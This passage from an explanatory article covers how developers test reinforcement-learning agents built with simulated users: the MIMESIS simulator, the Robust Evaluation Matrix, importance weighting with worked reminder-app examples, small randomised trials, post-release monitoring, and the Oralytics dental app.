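*MIMESIS* first trained a language model on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in a conversation. It then used 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, to teach the simulator to produce a private thought, hidden from the agent, before each message.

The 13 patterns of difficult behaviour came from the same conversations. They include judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, and not answering a request for clarification. The simulator was trained to produce them in customer service scenarios, and it earned more reward when the behaviour appeared, came at a suitable moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the case. Two thirds of these scenarios called for a difficult behaviour.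 That share was chosen, not estimated from real customers, so the simulated users could be harder to serve than real ones.

Evidence from τ-bench suggests that an agent succeeds at a similar rate with the larger MIMESIS simulator and with people. The two rates differed by a weighted average of 6.9 percentage points across tasks of different difficulty, compared with 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 played the customer. But *MIMESIS* describes the agent in this comparison as GPT-5.5 and gives its success rate with people as 63.6%, exactly the figure that Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, the simulated customers were served by a better agent than the people were. That may account for part of the higher success with simulated customers, and the simulator that came closest to 63.6% may be harder to serve than people are.

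Agents that practised with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across the nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. In another version, a language model turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice on each of the agent's replies. The agent learned from this advice during training and averaged 31.1 without it afterwards.

No people took part in these comparisons, but the gain might carry over to them, since GPT-5.5 was acting as a role-player and Suh and colleagues found that people preferred an assistant trained on a more realistic user. In the same experiment, however, the assistant trained on the plain role-player scored at least 11 points higher than the untrained assistant with each of the five simulated users, yet people did not prefer it to the untrained one.

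## Testing the policy before release and correcting it afterwards

A developer who had tested that assistant only on the five simulated users would have released it with confidence. Such tests can't prevent every mistake of this kind, but they take few resources and don't disturb real users, so it makes sense to run them first and discard the policies that fail. The developer then puts the remaining policies through tests that involve real people: an estimate from records of random actions, a small trial, and a closely monitored release.

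### Testing on unfamiliar user models

A policy usually scores too high when tested on the user model it was trained on. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes a check for tutoring programs. The developer fits several student models to past records, simulates every candidate policy on each model, and records the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each policy. Suh and colleagues' scores for assistants tested with unfamiliar simulated users form the same kind of table.

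Scores should be compared within each row, since some user models predict higher scores for every policy. If a new policy beats the old one in every row, its advantage doesn't depend on the details of one model. If it wins only in the row for the user model it was trained on, the advantage probably comes from that model's errors.

One of the paper's two case studies is a program that teaches fractions to fourth and fifth graders. The researchers fitted a model called G-SCOPE to earlier students' records and used it to derive policies that adapt the choice of problems to each student. They compared these with a fixed plan that cycles through the topics. The table shows average final test scores, out of 16, from *Where's The Reward?*, Doroudi's talk about reinforcement learning in teaching. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and deep knowledge tracing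 predicts answers with a neural network.

| Students | Fixed plan | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated with G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Simulated with deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real | 5.5 | 4.9 |

G-SCOPE predicted that the adaptive policy would raise scores by 3.2 points. The other two models predicted a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1.3, so a developer who saw all three rows would have had little reason to expect an improvement. Real students did slightly worse with the adaptive policy, though the difference was not significant. The researchers devised the matrix after this experiment failed, so the case shows that the matrix can explain a failure but not that it can predict one.

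The other case study also looks back at a finished experiment, in which Rafferty and colleagues taught people simple concepts, such as which number each letter stands for. They had simulated their teaching policies under three models of concept learning. This time the matrix results were favourable, and *Robust Evaluation Matrix* presents the case as evidence that the method can also identify policies likely to help real learners.

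The researchers then used the matrix to choose a very simple policy for a new experiment with the fractions program. It ordered problems by the average time earlier students had needed, shortest first, and skipped any whose skills the student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores by between 0.31 and 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. In the experiment with 220 real students, the average score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the fixed plan.

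The models all made the same mistake when they used earlier records to estimate how long a student would need for each problem. In those records, students had usually done the quick problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy gave the same problems at the start, students took much longer over them. These students also came from a different population. Doroudi concludes that the evaluation had not adequately considered either point.

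Adding more models fitted to the same records would not have helped, because their times would have come from those records too. A row in which early problems take twice as long would have been more useful. A developer can build such rows from the table of assumptions by changing one doubtful assumption at a time and simulating every policy again. If the new policy loses its advantage under a plausible change, the developer needs real data on that assumption before release.

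### Estimating a policy's value from random actions

If an app has sometimes chosen its actions at random, the developer can estimate how well a new policy would do without any user model. *Importance weighting* gives each record more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions, and less weight if it would have been less likely. The estimated reward is

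(1/m) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ)

where m is the number of records, R is the total reward in a record, and w is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would.

Suppose an app sends a reminder on a random quarter of evenings. Over 1,000 evenings, people walk on 100 of the 250 with a reminder and 150 of the 750 without one. A developer wants to know how often people would walk if the app sent a reminder on half of all evenings. An evening with a reminder gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and an evening without one gets 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The estimate is (100 × 2 + 150 × 0.67)/1,000, or 0.30 walks per evening. This is correct, because people walk on 40% of evenings with a reminder and 20% of those without, and the average of the two is 30%.

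When a policy makes several decisions about the same person, the weight on that person's record is the product of the ratios for each decision. Suppose the old app tossed a fair coin each evening, and the new policy follows a fixed schedule. Over two evenings, one record in four matches the schedule and gets a weight of 4, while the others get 0. Over ten evenings, one record in 1,024 matches and gets a weight of 1,024. The average weight stays at 1, but the variance of the weights grows from 3 to 1,023 because the estimate depends on fewer people. Doroudi points out that testing a policy with 20 choices between two activities would take more than 2²⁰ students, about a million, and testing one with 50 choices would take more than 2⁵⁰.

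The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average over many sets of records, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. With 100 records of ten evenings each, there is a 91% chance that none matches the schedule, which makes the estimate zero however good the schedule is. This is how importance weighting can rank the worse of two policies higher more often than not, as Doroudi warns. The estimate for a good policy that differs greatly from the old one is usually far too low and occasionally far too high.

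Developers can reduce the noise by weighting each reward only by the decisions made before it, since later decisions can't have affected it. They also need a record of the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If it never sent reminders in the morning, developers can't estimate the effect of morning reminders by reweighting its data.

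Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used this method on Refraction, an online game in which children learn about fractions by splitting laser beams. The agent chooses six of seven concepts and their order, and the game teaches each concept over a few levels. Six decisions are few enough for importance weighting. For about six weeks the game chose at random among the permitted concepts, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. There were 560 permitted orders, so on average no more than about 20 players completed each one.

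Mandel and colleagues evaluated more than 20 policies, most of them derived from player models they had fitted to these records. To check that a policy would still work when the mix of players changed, as in a school holiday, they divided the records into five periods and tested each policy on a period they had not used to derive it. Their results also show why a developer shouldn't choose a user model by its predictions alone. As they increased the number of hidden states in one type of model from 5 to 20, its predictions of new players kept improving, but the estimated value of the resulting policy peaked at 10 states.

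They then randomly assigned 2,000 new players to four policies, 500 to each. The agent's reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the first one. The adaptive policy with the highest estimated reward earned 32% more than either a random order or the game designers' order, a difference of 0.38 concepts, or about one level of the game. The best fixed order was not significantly better than random. All four results fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates, although many of those intervals were wide.

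This is good evidence that a policy derived from a user model can help real people when the developer uses real data to choose the policy. It is weaker evidence about learning, because players took no exam and could advance through many levels by trial and error.

For policies that make many decisions, developers often estimate value with a fitted model instead, which brings back the problem that importance weighting avoids. In a Stanford course project, Bora trained several policies on 503 tutoring sessions from a real product and evaluated them this way. One policy seemed to beat the human tutors by 58%. Bora concluded that the gain was an evaluation error, partly because the policy acted almost the same as before. A very large predicted gain from a very small change in behaviour is a reason to doubt the estimate.

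### A small trial with two comparison groups

A policy that passes these tests is ready for a small randomised trial. One group of users gets the pre-trained agent, another gets a simple rule, such as a reminder on dry Sunday mornings, and a third gets an agent with no pre-training. Comparing the pre-trained agent with the rule shows whether an agent is worth having, and comparing it with the untrained agent shows whether the simulated users helped. Without the third group, a developer could credit the simulator with a success that came entirely from learning after release, or miss that pre-training made the agent worse, as in the earlier example of users who want either 3 or 14 reminders a week.

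The rule should be one that a competent designer would use. Doroudi reviewed 27 papers that compared adaptive teaching policies with other policies on real students. Fourteen found a significant advantage for the adaptive policy, but seven of those compared it only with a random order or with other reinforcement-learning policies. Of the nine papers that found no difference, only three were limited to such comparisons. Experts' rules can also be weak. In Refraction, the designers' order did no better than a random one, so the rule is worth testing as well as the agent.

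A small trial can detect serious harm but not small differences. Suppose half of the people given the simple rule are still using the app after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 25% among people given the agent, a developer needs about 58 people per group. To detect a drop to 45%, the developer needs about 1,565 per group.

A good simulator may even be more informative than a live trial when the difference between two policies is small. YouTube Music shows new users a selection of artists and asks them to pick the ones they like. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* describes tests of a method for choosing which artists to show. The researchers trained simulated users on responses to the old method and used them to predict the effect of a new one. They also ran a live experiment and checked the actual effect after the launch.

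| Source | Users | Change in number of artists picked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −0.11% to +2.83% |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% | −5.05% to +3.04% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.03% to +2.36% |

The simulation came closer to the final result than the live experiment, but the intervals overlap and all include zero, so this could be luck. In another test, the simulation ranked three versions of a method in the same order as a large live experiment, while only one of three smaller live experiments produced that order. There are six ways to rank three versions, so the simulation had a one-in-six chance of matching by luck.

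According to the paper, such simulations can be informative when the training data are varied and the new policy is not radically different from earlier ones. An agent that sends reminders in a setting where no app has sent them before meets neither condition, so its developer still has to run the trial.

### How much simulated experience should count

An agent that keeps learning after release has to combine real responses with what it learned in simulation. The developer decides how much weight each gets, sometimes without noticing. In the earlier bargaining example, the user model predicts that people accept an offer of 40% of the pot with probability 0.80, but the real probability is 0.65. If the agent has played 10,000 simulated games with the 40% offer, it starts with 8,000 acceptances and 2,000 refusals on record.

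For simplicity, let the agent always make the offer with the highest estimated share. A 40% offer leaves it 60% of the pot, and it expects to keep 0.475 by offering half, so it will switch to an even split when its estimate of the acceptance rate for the 40% offer falls below 0.475/0.6, or 0.792. After n real games, it will on average have recorded 8,000 + 0.65n acceptances in 10,000 + n games. The estimate reaches the switching point when

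(8,000 + 0.65n)/(10,000 + n) = 0.792

With the unrounded switching point, n is just over 588, so the agent switches after about 589 real games. If the developer scales down all the simulated counts by the same factor, the agent switches sooner.

| Simulated acceptances | Simulated refusals | Real games before the agent switches |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 589 |
| 800 | 200 | 59 |
| 80 | 20 | 6 |

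The agent loses 0.085 of a pot on each 40% offer, so with the full counts it loses about 50 pots before it switches. A cold-start agent that made each of the three offers 100 times and then kept to whichever did best would lose 17.5 pots during the trials and settle on the even split about 99% of the time. Here the warm start with full counts is clearly worse than none, although the user model ranked the best offer a very close second. With counts of 80 and 20, the warm start loses only about half a pot.

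Low counts also let bad luck override a good user model. An agent that starts with 80 acceptances and 20 refusals will abandon the 40% offer if the first two real people refuse it. If the user model were right, that would happen 4% of the time. The mistake would do little harm in this example because the two offers are almost equally good. But if the simulator correctly showed that an action was dangerous, the developer would not want a few real interactions to override that.

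The number of simulated games does not measure how accurate the simulator is. A developer who starts with 8,000 simulated acceptances and 2,000 refusals is assuming that the simulated rate is typically within 0.4 percentage points of the real one. A developer who has tested the user model on people can choose a more realistic number. If the predicted acceptance rate is p and the typical error is e, the simulated experience should count as about p(1 − p)/e² − 1 games. With p = 0.80, that is 15 games for a typical error of 10 percentage points and 63 for an error of 5 points.

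Many agents store what they have learned in a neural network, which has no counts to shrink. Developers can get a similar effect by adjusting how much each real response changes the network, or by limiting how much simulated data they mix with the real data.

### What further learning cannot repair

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning after release to correct for differences between people. The bargaining example shows that this can work, but it may take a long time. If an app sent each user three reminders a week, an agent that learned about each user separately would need almost four years to match the 589 games in that example. An agent that pooled the responses of 100 users would need two weeks, but it would learn only what suits them on average.

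The agent also can't correct its underestimate of an action's value if it never takes that action. Occasional random actions, like those in HeartSteps, solve this if the developer is willing to expose users to them.

More data can't correct a wrong reward. If an app's reward counts clicks on reminders, further learning will make the app better at getting clicks, even from people who never exercise afterwards. A developer can notice this only by measuring something the agent isn't trained to increase.

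The agent also can't learn to respond to something it doesn't observe. The policy in the PAUL trial had no information about the weather. With enough data, it could have learned how well reminders work on average, but not to withhold them when it rains. If it rains more in one month than the next, the agent may also wrongly attribute the effect of the weather to a change in the users.

Finally, the agent gets no more data from users who have left. If the least responsive users leave, the agent's estimates of its own success rise even though it isn't helping anyone more than before. The developer can penalize the agent whenever someone leaves, but the agent learns from each departure only after it has lost the user.

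### Monitoring and returning to the simple rule

After release, the developer can compare the user model's predictions with people's real responses. If the model predicts 80 acceptances in 100 games and people accept only 65 times, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone typically changes the count by about 4. The comparison should cover each group of users separately, because Gao and colleagues' tutoring results show that a good average can hide harm to a few users. Small groups take longer to check because they play fewer games. If the model predicts 16 acceptances in 20 games, a count of 13 could easily be chance.

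Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If the developer checks new data every week and reacts whenever the count is more than two standard deviations below the expected value, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 70%, even if the user model is perfect. With a limit of three standard deviations, the chance is about 7%. It is best to set the limits before release, so that a bad result can't influence the choice. For a reminder app, the limits might look like this.

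| What the developer observes | Response |
|---|---|
| A group's responses are three standard deviations below the prediction | That group gets the simple rule while the developer investigates |
| Clearly more people leave than under the simple rule | Everyone gets the simple rule |
| The app lacks the data it needs for a decision | The simple rule makes that decision |
| The app sends far more or fewer reminders than planned | The developer looks for a technical fault |

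Accurate predictions don't show that the policy is good, so the developer should keep some randomly chosen users on the simple rule after release. If these users do as well as the agent's users, the agent isn't improving on the rule. The second limit in the table also requires this group.

Technical faults can do as much damage as a wrong user model. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures in online AI systems can spread quickly and unnoticed, and recommends planning a fallback for them. A daily count of messages sent would reveal a fault like the one that blocked reminders in the PAUL trial for up to three weeks.

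Switching to the simple rule protects users but doesn't correct the agent. The developer still has to find out which assumption failed, change the user model, retrain the policy and repeat the tests. Records from the release can help if they include the probability of each action the agent took, because importance weighting requires those probabilities. Without some randomness in the agent's choices, the new records would have the same gaps as the earlier records that made simulation necessary.

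### Oralytics: simulated users for choosing an algorithm

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. It receives data from an electric toothbrush and decides twice a day, an hour before the user normally brushes, whether to send an encouraging message. Its developers used simulated users to choose the settings of an algorithm that would then learn from real people. This is more cautious than training a policy on simulated users, because an error in the simulator could make the algorithm learn poorly but could not give the app a complete policy that was wrong.

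Trella, Zhang and colleagues had very little data. The algorithm's initial beliefs came from an earlier study that, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending them any messages. For the simulator, *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023) used another study with better sensors but only 13 people, who received no messages either. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, which first determines whether the person brushes at all and then how well.

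The records could not show how people respond to messages, so the researchers had to guess. They made the size of a message's effect on each simulated user depend on that person's fitted model, and assumed that a message never makes the next brushing worse. They also assumed that people habituate if they receive too many messages. A message then keeps 80%, 50% or none of its effect, depending on which of three versions of the simulator is used. Users recover if the app sends fewer messages for a week.

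The algorithm considers only the immediate effect of a message, because the researchers expected to have too little data to learn the delayed effects. To compensate, they added a penalty to the reward. The basic reward is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus any time spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. The penalty subtracts ξ₁ for a message to someone who has brushed well recently and received messages on more than about half of recent occasions. It subtracts ξ₂ for a message to anyone who has received them on more than about 80% of recent occasions.

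To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, Trella and colleagues simulated a trial with 72 users and 140 decisions per user, and repeated it 100 times for each combination of values. They measured brushing quality for the average user and for a user at the 25th percentile, so that the average would not hide poor results for people who brushed badly. Using no penalty gave the worst results on both measures in all three versions of the simulator. The best values varied, and larger penalties generally worked better when habituation was stronger. As a compromise, the researchers planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

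Varying the strength of habituation is a good way to deal with an effect that nobody has measured. But the simulated users habituate at the same thresholds that trigger the penalty, so the penalty starts at exactly the right moment. Real people may tire of messages earlier or later. All three versions also include some habituation, which nearly guarantees that a penalty will help. A fairer test would have included users who habituate at other thresholds and users who don't habituate at all.

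The developers tried a pilot version with ten people in spring 2023 (*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, 2024). The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 participants taking part for 70 days each (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024). Outside companies supplied the app and toothbrush data, so the developers couldn't control whether it arrived. When the algorithm failed to retrieve the data it needed, the system used a fallback decision.

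The trial showed that such an agent can run in a clinical study, but not whether it improves brushing, because all the participants used the app, leaving no comparison group. The algorithm chose its messages partly at random, so the data can help show the effects of individual messages. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, resampled the data to examine their design choices and planned to start a randomised trial in spring 2025.

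With 79 participants, Oralytics could make at most 11,060 decisions, so its starting assumptions mattered. A large tutoring service has far more data. Schmucker (2025), a study with data from one million students, describes an online system that learns which hints and explanations to give students after a wrong answer. At that scale, a developer can randomly assign each kind of help to a small share of students and quickly get reliable results. Simulated students would add little to decisions about a single hint, but they could still help with choosing long sequences of lessons, because even a million students are too few to try every order.
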